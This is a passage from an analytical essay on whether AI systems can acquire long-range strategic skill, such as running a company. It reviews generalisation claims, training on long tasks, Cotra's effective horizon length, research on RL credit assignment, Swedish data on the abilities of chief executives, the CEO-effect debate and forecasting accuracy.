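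That is close to what Chollet's rocket engineers do when they combine known physics with a few attempts. An executive deciding whether to trust the finance department's forecast faces a similar problem, but the executive's experiments are much slower, and economics is a less dependable guide than the physics of heat.

### Who expects this to work

Some of the most confident statements come from Anthropic, which sells the models. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that in August 2025 Amodei said he had some evidence that continual learning was easier than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that there was a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two, and that broad training and long prompts might be enough without it.

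He also put the chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90 per cent. Part of his remaining doubt concerned tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars. He said Anthropic was already seeing substantial generalisation from verifiable tasks to others, but this is a company's account of its own models.

Karpathy holds a weaker version of this view. He thinks pre-training gives models general problem-solving abilities as well as knowledge, but suspects that they rely on the knowledge too much, which makes them worse at handling situations unlike anything on the internet. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep the problem-solving abilities, which he calls the cognitive core. If he is right, having read every business book may help a model less than one would expect. In October 2025, he expected AI agents to be able to work like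 employees in about a decade.

Sutskever agrees that a general ability could carry over to almost any job, but he thinks of it as an ability to learn. He described to Patel a system like a "superintelligent 15-year-old" that knows little and goes out to become a programmer or a doctor. Such a system would need a period of trial and error in each job, which is a much smaller obstacle in programming than in running a company.

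### What the view predicts

If performance depends mostly on general skills, abilities should rise together across domains, including those developers never trained for. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, but developers train for many skills at once, so this pattern alone can't show that one skill improved another. It would be better evidence if each new generation of models needed fewer examples to learn an unfamiliar task.

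Amodei told Patel that his view would have failed if models mastered the checkable tasks and many of those skills generalised, but the models never fully covered the tasks that nobody can check. A few years of rapid progress in mathematics and code with little improvement in strategic judgement would therefore count heavily against his view.

Amodei also made a guess that Patel can test in his own office: within one to three years, an AI system would be as good a video editor as a person who had worked for Patel for six months. He called this roughly an even bet. Success would show that a model can learn one employer's tastes from records and conversation. It would be weaker evidence that a model can learn strategy, because an editor finds out within days whether Patel likes a clip. Tests such as *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), which requires agents to make long-term decisions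 under uncertainty, come closer to the executive's problem. If models with much stronger general skills did no better on such tests until developers trained them on similar ones, that would seriously weaken Ngo's argument.

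## The case for training on long tasks directly, and what delayed feedback costs

If general skills don't carry over far enough, developers could train systems directly on long tasks. People who favour this accept that there are too few examples of strategic decisions, and they propose to create more. Developers could build practice environments and simulated firms, use existing products as exercises, or let systems learn from the work they do for customers.

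In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler expected developers to automate one bounded task after another, including the tasks of AI research itself, until new AI services became cheap to produce. A firm could then buy separate services for forecasting demand, setting prices and drafting plans, so it wouldn't need one system with all of a chief executive's skills. But someone would still have to choose between the plans, and there are few examples from which to learn how.

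In 2025 Mechanize, the start-up that Erdil co-founded, suggested that long exercises could come from what it calls replication training. A model receives a detailed specification of an existing program and must write its own version, and a test then compares how the two behave. The program can be anything from a small command-line tool to an application that took a team years to build. However long the work takes, the reward stays verifiable because the result can be checked against the original. But the exercise starts after somebody has decided what to build, and many of a chief executive's hardest decisions come before that.

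In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern RL, argued that agents should learn mainly from long streams of their own actions in the real world and the results of those actions. Rewards would come from measurements, such as exam results for a tutoring agent, rather than a person's opinion of each answer. Businesses already measure profit, staff turnover and market share, so they have plenty of possible rewards, but they lack independent trials.

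Deployment can supply those trials where a business has many similar units. If a retail chain put an AI manager in each of 10,000 shops, it would collect 10,000 shop-years of experience every year, and every copy of the system could learn from all of it, which no human manager can do. A company that builds nuclear power stations would learn much more slowly, and somebody would have to pay for its experiments.

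Developers can also have a model write the exercises. In *Explorer-Zero*, Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026) trained a proposer, a model that explores a simulated environment, takes a series of actions and describes the result as a task. A second model, the solver, starts from the same point and tries to reach the same result. The proposer's reward favours tasks that the solver completes about half the time, so the exercises can get harder as the solver improves. On AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, the solver completed 59.67 per cent of test tasks without training on any human-written exercises. Training on human-written exercises gave 62.65 per cent, but people had spent five months producing AppWorld's data. The model's exercises were therefore nearly as good, although the researchers already had an environment that they could reset at will, and a program could check its state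 exactly.

For much longer tasks, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) described a population of agents that compete and cooperate in rich simulated worlds, over episodes lasting several subjective years. A subjective year is as much experience as a person would have in a year, though a fast computer might get through several in a few hours. This resembles the social arms race that Ngo thought developers could recreate. OpenAI had tried this on a small scale with teams of agents that played hide-and-seek and developed strategies and counter-strategies nobody had taught them. Cotra added that the contest isn't essential, since a model could instead spend a few subjective years writing a novel and then have a person judge it.

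### Simulating markets and voters

The usual objection is that nobody can simulate markets and voters faithfully. People wrote the rules of Go, but nobody has written down how customers choose a bank or voters choose a party. To simulate the response to a new fuel tax, a developer must first assume how voters respond, and the system then learns those assumptions. Real voters also change their minds once they see what the other parties do.

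Developers could use language models to simulate the voters. The models might give more varied and realistic answers than a set of equations, but an agent that practiced campaigning on them for millions of rounds would probably find phrases that work on the models but not on real people.

Defenders can reply that a simulation doesn't have to be accurate if it is varied enough. To train a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube, OpenAI varied the friction, the size of the cube and other properties so widely in simulation that the real hand was like one more variation. Developers could place an agent in thousands of invented economies with different tastes, laws and rivals. The agent couldn't rely on memorising one economy, so it would have to learn to find out which kind it was in.

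This reply works only if the real economy falls within the range of the simulated ones. OpenAI's engineers knew roughly which physical properties mattered for the cube, but economists have no such list for a market. A bank run can start with a rumour, and training in economies without rumours would not prepare an agent for that. Simulation is more promising for the parts of an executive's job whose rules are well known, such as managing cash and stock.

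### The arithmetic of a late reward

Delayed feedback is a problem even with a perfect simulator. Suppose a task has H steps and an agent avoids a dead end at each step with probability p. If the steps are independent and the agent can't recover from a dead end, it reaches the reward with probability p^H. For p = 0.99, that is about 37 per cent at 100 steps but 0.004 per cent at 1,000 steps, or one success in about 23,000 attempts.

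Raising p to 0.999 would bring the success rate at 1,000 steps back to 37 per cent. But the agent gets so few rewards that it struggles to learn which changes would raise p. The formula underestimates how often most businesses succeed, because they survive many bad decisions and correct them later. It fits better when a single mistake, such as running out of cash, ends the business.

Liu and colleagues describe how rare success affects a common form of RL. The algorithm makes a group of G attempts at the same task and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If all the attempts fail, or all succeed, the rewards are identical and the algorithm learns nothing from that group. When each attempt succeeds with probability s, the share of such groups is s^G + (1 − s)^G. With eight attempts per group, that share is less than 1 per cent when the success rate is 50 per cent, but 92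 per cent when the success rate is 1 per cent. Larger groups help, but their size has to grow roughly in proportion to 1/s.

The philosopher Toby Ord made a related calculation in 2025. In pre-training, a model can learn from every token. In RL with a single pass-or-fail reward, it may write tens of thousands of tokens and then receive at most one bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question. Ord concluded that moving from pre-training to this kind of RL reduces the information a model can learn from in an hour of training by a factor of a thousand to a million. The reward provides even less information when success is very rare. At one success in 23,000 attempts, the average result provides less than a thousandth of a bit, because failure was almost certain.

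Ord's figure measures the amount of information, not its value. Many of the bits in a page of text concern spelling and names, while the single bit at the end of a project indicates whether the work succeeded. If a pre-trained model can already do most of the steps, a few such bits may be enough to teach it which steps to choose. But each bit still takes more resources to obtain as the attempts get longer.

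### Effective horizon length

Cotra combined these difficulties into one quantity, the effective horizon length. This is how much data, measured in subjective seconds, a model must process on average to tell with a given level of confidence whether a small change to the model improves or worsens its performance. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes her list of things that can lengthen it, which includes rare or noisy rewards, slow consequences, chance, and rare but important inputs. Backgammon, for example, has short games but may have a long effective horizon because of the dice.

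A company gives a more extreme example. Suppose that annual returns vary by 30 percentage points (their standard deviation) for reasons unrelated to strategy, and that a change in strategy adds one point. The average over n firm-years has a random error of 30/√n points. To stand out from chance by the usual standard, the gain must be at least 1.96 times as large as that error, so:

n = (1.96 × 30 ÷ 1)² ≈ 3,500 firm-years

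This estimate is lenient because it assumes that we already know the average return without the change, and even then a true one-point gain would pass the test only about half the time. We would need about 14,000 firm-years in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gain by comparing them. If returns varied as much between shops, the chain with 10,000 shops could collect that much data in about three years, while an industry with 50 firms would need more than five centuries. Large effects are much easier to detect. By the lenient formula, a mistake that lowers returns by ten points a year shows up after about 35 firm-years.

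Cotra used effective horizon length to estimate how much computing it would take to train transformative AI, by which she meant roughly a system that could speed up economic growth tenfold:

training computation = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of arithmetic operations the model performs per subjective second, H is now the effective horizon length, and P is the number of adjustable weights. The last part, K × P^α, is the number of examples the model needs, each H seconds long. K and α are estimated from theory and earlier experiments.

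One of her examples was a network that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumed an effective horizon of one hour, about 3 billion weights and 10¹¹ operations per second. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, the network would need about 65 billion hour-long examples. She estimated that training would take 2 × 10²⁵ operations and cost about $200 million at 2020 prices.

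AI Futures Project objects that there aren't a billion video games, and that playing a billion ten-hour games would take ten billion hours. A million copies of a model playing at once could finish in about 14 months, so the shortage of games is the harder limit. Developers have even fewer companies and election campaigns for a model to practise on.

For transformative AI, Cotra considered three ranges of effective horizon:

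| Effective horizon length | Median horizon | Median training computation (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10³¹ |
| 17 minutes to 12 days | 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 10³⁸ |

The last figure is ten million times the first. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible.

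Cotra took long horizons seriously mainly because she thought a transformative system would need to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. DeepMind's AlphaStar played the equivalent of 400,000 years of StarCraft, while professional players practise for a few years. Cotra doubted that researchers could design a learning method as efficient as people's by hand, and expected that training would have to discover one. If people's learning method came from evolution's slow feedback, it might take months or years of experience to tell which of two similar models learns better.

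She also gave reasons why the horizon might be shorter. OpenAI's Dota system played strongly with a horizon of only two minutes, although she put a typical game at about 20 minutes. Its fast combat made up for a mediocre grasp of whole-game strategy. Similarly, an AI chief executive might succeed without being an exceptional strategist by answering every supplier within a minute and revising every price each hour.

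Most jobs involve tasks of many lengths, and Cotra used a simple model to show how much the mixture matters. It has ten timescales, from one second to a billion seconds (about 32 years), each ten times longer than the one before. A share q of the training examples have the shortest length, the same share of the remainder have the next, and so on. If q is 0.8, only one example in about two million lasts the full 32 years and the average length is 15 minutes. If q is 0.2, 13 per cent last that long and the average is 4.4 years. The resources needed for training therefore depend heavily on how much a model can learn from short tasks, and Ngo and the sceptics disagree about how much that is.

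*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, suggests that running a company could have a horizon up to 100 million times as long as that of balancing a pole on one's hand. But the researcher concluded, with little confidence, that horizon length isn't a practical way to predict training costs, because it is hard to measure and developers can do most of the training on shorter or easier tasks. The researcher thought that executives probably learn much of their job from shorter tasks, but that nobody knew how to divide the job into those tasks or how important each one was.

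Effective compute has also grown faster per year than Cotra estimated, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. That growth makes long training runs in simulation more affordable, but it doesn't shorten the wait for feedback from real projects, such as opening a factory.

### Does the cost have to grow with the horizon?

Theorists have shown that a long horizon is less of an obstacle in principle than p^H suggests. In *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) studied problems small enough for an algorithm to list every possible state and action. They found an algorithm for which the required number of episodes, or complete attempts, grows only with powers of the horizon's logarithm. This refuted other researchers' conjecture that the number must grow at least in proportion to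 some power of the horizon itself. If the horizon goes from 100 steps to 10,000, its logarithm doubles.

Their algorithm starts with a large but finite set of strategies, at least one of which must be close to the best. If the agent has already seen what happens when it takes a certain action in a certain state, it can reuse that record to simulate other strategies that take the same action there. It goes back to the environment only when its records are likely to run out. An agent that waits for a lucky run of a thousand correct steps does none of this, so p^H describes it much better than it describes their algorithm.

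The theorem has conditions that a company doesn't meet. The total reward of an episode must lie between 0 and 1, and the number of states must stay the same as the horizon grows. The bound on episodes also rises with about the fifth power of the number of states. A company described by just 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million states, which gives 10³⁰ when raised to the fifth power. The theorem limits only the number of episodes. The algorithm still needs a lot of computing to evaluate an enormous set of strategies, and each episode could still last ten years.

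Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) tested part of the problem in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*. They used RL to train networks to label handwritten digits, with an immediate reward for each correct label. They then made the task artificially harder by having the algorithm credit each reward to a longer series of earlier actions, most of which were unrelated to it. They varied this horizon from 1 to 256 steps.

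The number of labels a network had to attempt before reaching 99 per cent accuracy was roughly a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon. The fixed part comes from the difficulty of recognising digits, and the proportional part comes from poor credit assignment. If the two parts were equal at a horizon of 100, going from 1 step to 100 would only about double the number of labels needed, but going from 1,000 to 10,000 would require about nine times as many.

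Hilton and colleagues also studied how the best model size grows with the computing budget. The size follows a power law, with an exponent that sets how fast it grows and a coefficient that sets the starting level. The horizon mostly changed the coefficient, so a longer horizon multiplied the computing each model size required without clearly changing how fast that requirement grew for larger models. This supports Cotra's use of the horizon as a multiplier, though her formula leaves out the fixed part.

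In this experiment each digit was independent of the last, so no action had later consequences. The networks did not need to explore, and every correct answer earned a reward. An executive's rewards are rare and noisy, and Hilton and colleagues warn that rarity and noise could both change the exponent as well as the coefficient. Comparing different games gives some idea of how large the multiplier can be. To use computing power most efficiently, a model playing a one-against-one version of Dota 2 needed about 2,000 times as much training as a model of the same size labelling digits.

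*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) reports the least encouraging results. The study tested offline RL, in which an algorithm learns from existing records and can't try anything new. A system that learned strategy from company archives would be in the same position. The records covered four tasks in which simulated robots moved cubes, pressed buttons to solve a puzzle or walked through a maze. They contained up to a billion steps, a thousand times the usual amount. None of the four standard methods tested solved all four tasks. Every method failed completely at the task with eight cubes, and success rates often levelled off far below 100 per cent as the data grew. Making the models up to 35 times larger didn't solve the problem.

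Park and colleagues attribute much of this to how many algorithms learn a value function, the kind of estimate that Sutskever compared to emotions. The algorithm might set Monday's estimate using Monday's reward and its own estimate for Tuesday, and set Tuesday's using its estimate for Wednesday. Any error in Friday's estimate then spreads back to Monday, and over a long horizon these errors add up. Next-token prediction avoids this because the correct token is always in the text.

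They tested the explanation with a simulated combination lock with 256 to 4,096 positions, where one wrong choice sent the agent back to the start. An algorithm that updated its estimates one step at a time did worse as the lock got longer, and its errors grew with the distance from the end. An algorithm that used 64 steps of actual results before relying on an estimate was much more accurate.

The same change helped on many of the robot tasks, as did splitting the agent in two, with one part choosing an intermediate goal and the other choosing the movements to reach it. Only methods that combined both changes made real progress on all four tasks, and even they didn't master them with a billion steps of data. But using longer stretches of recorded results assumes that the recorded behaviour was nearly optimal within each stretch. Applied to company archives, this approach would credit or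 blame a decision for whatever the managers did in the following months.

Park and colleagues made the tasks easier than real ones. The agents received exact positions instead of camera images, the tests stayed within the training distribution, and the records covered the necessary movements well. Company archives offer none of these advantages. But the networks had no pre-training, so the experiment doesn't show how a language model with broad knowledge would learn from long records.

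### Shortening the wait

Intermediate rewards are another way to avoid waiting for the final result. In Explorer-Zero, the proposer saves the state of the environment after each part of its own task. A solver that fails overall still gets credit for the parts it completed, so the algorithm can learn from a group of failed attempts as long as some got further than others.

A company's equivalents might be signing a supplier, opening a factory and winning the first thousand customers, but it is hard to know whether these steps lead to a profitable firm. The proposer's checkpoints were certain to lie on a path to the goal because it had just followed that path. A start-up can raise money, hire quickly and pass every other usual milestone and still go bankrupt. An agent rewarded for milestones may become very good at reaching them while the business gets worse.

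Human judgement can also stand in for a distant result. Cotra's analogy is a child who brushes her teeth because her parents approve, long before she could notice the benefit. A board could score an AI executive's plans as soon as it reads them. This removes nearly all the delay, but the system learns what the board believes about good strategy, including the board's mistakes. If Kahneman is right that companies mistake luck for wisdom, the system will learn to do the same. Training on past forecasting questions avoids that particular problem, because the outcomes are already known.

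Developers can also limit how long an agent works on each attempt. In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) varied the number of interactions an agent could have with AppWorld and with a test of software tools. As the limit increased, success rose at first and then levelled off, while resource use kept rising. They also cite earlier reports that agents given a generous limit from the start fell into repetitive, unproductive actions, and that their training sometimes collapsed.

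Their solution adjusts the limit during training. It takes the length that 90 per cent of recent successful attempts stayed within, adds a small margin, and moves the limit gradually towards the result. On AppWorld this used up to 25 per cent fewer tokens per training step and gave the best success rates of the methods they compared. But the limit depends on successful attempts, so if an agent never completes a long task, the algorithm gets no signal that the task needed more time. The number of interactions also differs from the planning horizon, since an executive can sign a twenty-year lease in one action.

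Short-horizon pre-training could reduce the need for long examples more directly. Hernandez and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), measured how much pre-training on text helped models that then learned to write Python. They found that it was worth a certain amount of extra Python data:

D_T = 19,000 × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

Here D_F is the amount of Python in the later training, N is the number of weights, and D_T is the additional Python that a model without pre-training would need to perform equally well.

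We can apply this formula to long tasks to get a very rough estimate. Suppose a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ weights, Cotra's central estimate, would need 10 trillion long examples without pre-training. By the formula, pre-training would reduce that number by only about 13 per cent. With pre-training, a model a thousand times larger would need about 300 billion, a reduction of more than thirtyfold. However, each example would take about a thousand times as much computing to process, so the total computing for the long examples would rise about thirtyfold. This might be worthwhile for a developer who is short of data but not of computing.

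If each example were one year of a company's records, 300 billion examples would still require about a thousand years of records from every company in the world. But the estimate assumes that a formula for learning Python also holds for long tasks and for models far larger than those in the experiment. It also assumes that the larger model would need no more examples in total than the smaller one. The result is very sensitive to the two exponents, so the true saving could be much larger or smaller.

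## The case that long-range strategy leaves little to learn

Training on long tasks is worthwhile only if there is something to learn from long experience. In a 2022 essay, Barak and Edelman, computer scientists then at Harvard, doubt that there is much. The essay is mainly about whether AI systems could take control from people, but its central claim is about the value of strategic skill.

Proponents divide jobs by how soon someone can judge the work. A bridge has to stand for decades, but engineers can test the design before anyone builds it, so proponents count engineering as short-term work. A company's ten-year strategy is long-term work because nobody can assess it with confidence until the company has carried it out. Proponents accept, for the sake of argument, that developers may one day build AI systems that plan over years, but they argue that such systems would have little advantage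 in long-term work. They imagine a firm run entirely by AI competing with one that has a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and they don't expect the AI-run firm to win by much, if at all.

### How far ahead skill pays

The argument starts from the fact that prediction errors grow the further ahead we look, until they level off at the level of a simple rule of thumb. Weather forecasters do much better than the seasonal average for tomorrow but hardly better for a day three months away. Barak and Edelman quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to work in a "Goldilocks zone" between questions that a simple rule can answer and questions that nobody can.

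A small model reproduces this pattern. Suppose a firm's profit margin moves around a long-run average. Each year, 80 per cent of its gap from that average remains, and a random shock is added. One rule of thumb predicts that the margin will stay the same, and another predicts the long-run average. A skilled forecaster knows how fast the gap shrinks. If a is the share of today's gap expected to remain at the forecast horizon, the average squared errors, as multiples of the margin's long-run variance, are 2(1 − a) for the first rule, 1 for the second and 1 − a² for the skilled forecaster.

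| Horizon | "No change" | "Long-run average" | Skilled forecast | Gain over the better rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 3 years | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| 10 years | 1.79 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The gain is greatest when half of the gap remains, which here takes about three years. At ten years, the skilled forecaster's prediction is hardly more accurate than the average.

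But the location of the peak depends entirely on the assumption that the margin keeps 80 per cent of its gap each year. If it kept 95 per cent, skill would give the largest advantage at about thirteen years, which is longer than most chief executives stay in the job. Barak and Edelman give good reasons to expect a curve of this shape, but they don't measure where it peaks for corporate strategy.

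The bend can also move. Someone who saw part of next year's shock coming, perhaps by reading every supplier's accounts, would beat the "skilled" forecaster in the table. In a chaotic system such improvements have diminishing returns, because small errors grow exponentially. If errors double every month, measuring the starting point ten times more accurately extends the useful horizon by about 3.3 months, whether that horizon was one year or five. This is a strong argument against the possibility of forecasting the 2040s, but a weaker one against forecasting four months further ahead than competitors, which could be worth a lot of money.

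It is also possible to prepare well for a future one can't predict. A farmer who can't forecast next summer's rain can still dig a reservoir. And some quantities accumulate instead of returning to an average. A firm that earns one percentage point more than its rival each year, and reinvests it, will be about a third larger after 30 years, even if neither firm could have predicted anything about the economy in year 30. Barak and Edelman could reply that the extra point comes from many medium-term decisions, where they already expect AI to be strong. I think that's right, but a human chief executive's success may also come from those decisions.

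### The adviser and the chief executive

Barak and Edelman distinguish two ways a company could use AI for strategy. An AI adviser simulates the effects of a decision and justifies its recommendation by a measure that people understand, such as the market share gained by selling a product at a loss. An AI chief executive follows a strategy that has no short explanation. They compare it to a chess program that gives up its queen because it has an answer to every possible reply. The company's directors would have to trust it blindly for years. Barak and Edelman doubt that directors would do so, given how much people argue about the merits of human chief executives. They also see little evidence that such elaborate plans would work in an unpredictable world.

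Requiring an AI system to have strategies that take an exponentially large tree of moves to justify sets a very high bar. Human chief executives rarely have such strategies, and a system wouldn't need one to do their job as well as they do. Elsewhere in the essay, Barak and Edelman point out that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. Quantum mechanics took thousands of years to discover, yet undergraduates can learn it. If strategy is similar, a system could find a plan that none of a company's directors would have thought of and then explain it to them.

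Barak and Edelman might not object, because their contest counts a human chief executive who follows good AI advice as part of the human side. But the AI adviser would still show that deep learning can acquire strategic skill, even if a human formally makes the decisions.

They also expect developers to keep training systems with short-term objectives, partly because the learning signal in RL weakens as the horizon grows. Nor do they expect a system to make up for this by learning on the job. They calculate that a worker who reads ten pages a day takes in about 2 million tokens a year, while a model may train on a trillion, which they equate to 5 million years of reading. Their own figures give 500,000 years, which still supports their point. But reading may not be the right measure of what someone learns at work.

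In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Barak predicted that AI systems would reach "AGI level" in technical capabilities within two to four years, though he suspected the economic effects would take significantly longer. Both predictions are compatible with the claim that an AI engineer will be more useful than an AI chief executive.

### What the conscription tests show

Barak and Edelman look to human leaders for evidence about strategic skill. They reason that AI's main advantage will be in processing large amounts of information quickly, which intelligence tests roughly measure in humans. If that ability were the key to leading companies or countries, leaders should come from the top 0.1 per cent of test scores, about three standard deviations above the mean, but in Sweden they don't.

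The scores come from *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017), a study of whether democracies elect able people. Sweden tested nearly all its young men for military service, usually at 18. A written reasoning test gave each man a cognitive score from 1 to 9. A psychologist also interviewed those who scored at least 5 and rated their leadership on the same scale, based on qualities such as perseverance, initiative and tolerance of stress. Dal Bó and colleagues linked the scores of men born between 1951 and 1980 to their later occupations.

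| Group | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| All men tested | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Economists at universities | 7.0 | 5.9 |

The chief executives of the largest firms had cognitive scores about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and doctors about 1.2. Yet those chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman find it implausible that companies would do better with cleverer chief executives, given how much companies pay for the ones they have.

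The essay leaves out the leadership column, where the order of the two groups reverses. Companies seem to select for several qualities at once, and this alone would lower the average on any one of them. Suppose ten independent traits are equally useful to a chief executive, and boards choose people three standard deviations above the mean on the total. Those people would average 3 ÷ √10, or about 0.95, standard deviations above the mean on each trait. So a score of 0.85 is roughly what we would see if cognitive ability mattered as much as each of nine other traits, and it doesn't show that more cognitive ability would be useless.

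Doctors are also an awkward comparison because medical schools select by grades. Doctors' scores therefore partly reflect the entrance requirements, and may be weak evidence of how much the work itself rewards intelligence.

Scores also rise with the size of the firm, from 5.8 to 6.2 to 6.7, and keep rising beyond the top category in the table. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2015), in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, used the same military tests but sorted companies by assets. Chief executives of companies with more than 10 billion kronor (about $1.2 billion) averaged 7.2, compared with 7.5 for doctors, 7.1 for engineers and 6.7 for lawyers. Most of the gap that Barak and Edelman found is gone among chief executives of the largest companies. Scores rise with political office too. In Dal Bó and colleagues' data, the average cognitive score was 5.5 for unsuccessful candidates for municipal councils,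 5.9 for councillors, 6.2 for mayors and 6.4 for members of parliament.

Adams and colleagues, however, found that about 17 per cent of men had a higher cognitive score than the median chief executive of a large company, which puts that executive far below the top 0.1 per cent. Non-cognitive ability, as scored in the psychologists' interviews, predicted who would become a chief executive about twice as strongly as cognitive ability did. Even when they combined both scores with height, which was also predictive, the median large-company chief executive was only in the top 5 per cent. Male managers who had a better combination but no such job outnumbered large-company chief executives by more than a hundred to one. Boards evidently look for something else, or luck plays a large part in whom they pick.

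The hardest question is whether this evidence applies to abilities outside the human range. Shopkeepers in 1950 probably gained little profit from being quick at mental arithmetic. Computers that tracked every item in every branch later changed the whole trade, although in one sense they were just extremely quick at arithmetic. Barak and Edelman's evidence concerns differences of one or two standard deviations between people who all read at similar speeds and need sleep. They argue that returns diminish and see no reason to expect a sudden change at higher levels of ability, but the Swedish data can't test that.

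### How much chief executives matter

If strategy leaves little room for skill, it shouldn't matter much who runs a company. Management researchers have tried for decades to measure this "CEO effect". They usually take many firms' yearly returns on assets, remove whatever is typical of the year, the industry and the firm, and calculate how much of the remaining variation coincides with changes of chief executive.

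Markus Fitza, a management researcher, argued in 2014 that much of the measured effect of chief executives on company performance was luck. He used data on the 1,500 largest American firms from 1993 to 2012, according to Carrier Management (2015), a trade publication. The standard method attributed 17.7 per cent of the variation in performance to chief executives. When Fitza replaced every firm's returns with random numbers and ran the analysis again, it still attributed 13.3 per cent to them. After allowing for this, he could clearly distinguish only 3.9 to 5.0 per cent from chance.

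Random numbers produce an effect because the method calculates a separate average for each chief executive, and few serve long enough for their luck to even out, so some averages are high by chance. Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, repeated the exercise with 3,627 chief executives at 1,399 firms over 20,348 firm-years. The method fits 2,228 more averages than there are firms, so chance alone should produce an effect of 2,228 ÷ 20,348, or about 11 per cent, which matches what they found in their random data.

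Quigley and Graffin objected that Fitza had ignored a standard correction for this problem. With the correction, the effect fell to zero in the random data but was still 13 per cent in the real data. They preferred a multilevel model, which estimates how widely chief executives differ without treating each one's average as exact. That model put the effect at about 22 per cent in the real data and 0.1 per cent in the random data.

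Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect was almost indistinguishable from luck, whichever method was used. The random numbers in his first study were independent from one year to the next, but real luck can last, as when a rival's patent is struck down and a firm enjoys five good years under the same chief executive. *The CEO effect and performance variation over time* built this persistence into a multilevel model and found that Fitza's stronger claim was unwarranted too. It also called some much larger recent estimates spurious. Hambrick and Quigley (2014), in *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance*, presented a method that gives a much larger effect, and Keller, Glaum and colleagues (2023), in *The “CEO in context” technique revisited*, generally confirmed its result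 in a bigger sample. The size of the effect is still disputed, but a value near zero looks unlikely.

*Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020), a Danish study, avoids some of these problems by comparing firms' results when their chief executives were suddenly away in hospital with their results at other times. In data on 12,753 firms between 1996 and 2012, the absences significantly affected profitability and investment, especially in growing firms and in industries that depend on skilled staff. Other senior executives' hospital stays had no similar effect. This is good evidence that the chief executive's job matters. But an absent chief executive also stops answering questions and signing contracts, so the losses needn't come from a lack of long-range strategy.

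Small percentages in this literature can be misleading, because variance is measured in squared units. In Quigley and Graffin's multilevel model, chief executives differ with a standard deviation of about 3.7 percentage points of return on assets, while the average firm earned only 4.6 per cent. Applying Fitza's lowest figure, 3.9 per cent of the variance, to the same firms still gives a standard deviation of about 1.6 points a year. Most boards would welcome a gain of that size. A better chief executive can therefore be very valuable even if luck explains most of the differences between chief executives' records.

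The CEO effect also measures only how much chief executives differ from each other. If they were all equally good, it would be zero, no matter how much a far better one could achieve. Fitza's result is more damaging to the idea of learning strategy from company results, since it supports Kahneman's worry about mistaking luck for wisdom.

### Forecasting as a measurable case

Forecasting is easier to study than strategy because people can make many forecasts at once and eventually find out which were right. The usual measure is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event probability p, the score is (p − 1)² if it happens and p² if it doesn't, so lower is better and a permanent answer of 50 per cent earns 0.25. If the true chance of the event is q, the expected score is:

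(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

A better forecaster can reduce the first part, but nobody can reduce the second without information that changes q itself. Someone who says 70 per cent when the true chance is 60 per cent loses 0.01 on average through misjudgement and 0.24 through chance. Barak and Edelman argue that the second part is nearly all of the loss on distant questions.

Tetlock's own research partly supports them. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported on some 28,000 predictions by 284 experts in politics and economics. On average, the experts did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules. He later ran large forecasting tournaments and picked out the best participants, whom he called superforecasters. According to *Superforecasting* (2015), which he wrote with Dan Gardner, they were more accurate about events 300 days away than ordinary participants were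 about events 100 days away. Skilled forecasters could therefore predict much further ahead at a given level of accuracy. But most of the tournament questions covered a year or less, and Tetlock noted that experts' accuracy in his earlier research had declined towards chance for predictions about five years ahead.

The decline is faster for some questions than for others. Tetlock and colleagues later checked forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. A weapons programme takes years and leaves traces, whereas a border may move within weeks of a government's collapse. Some of an executive's long-range questions also have fairly certain answers, such as how many 18-year-olds there will be in 2040 or when a patent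 will expire.

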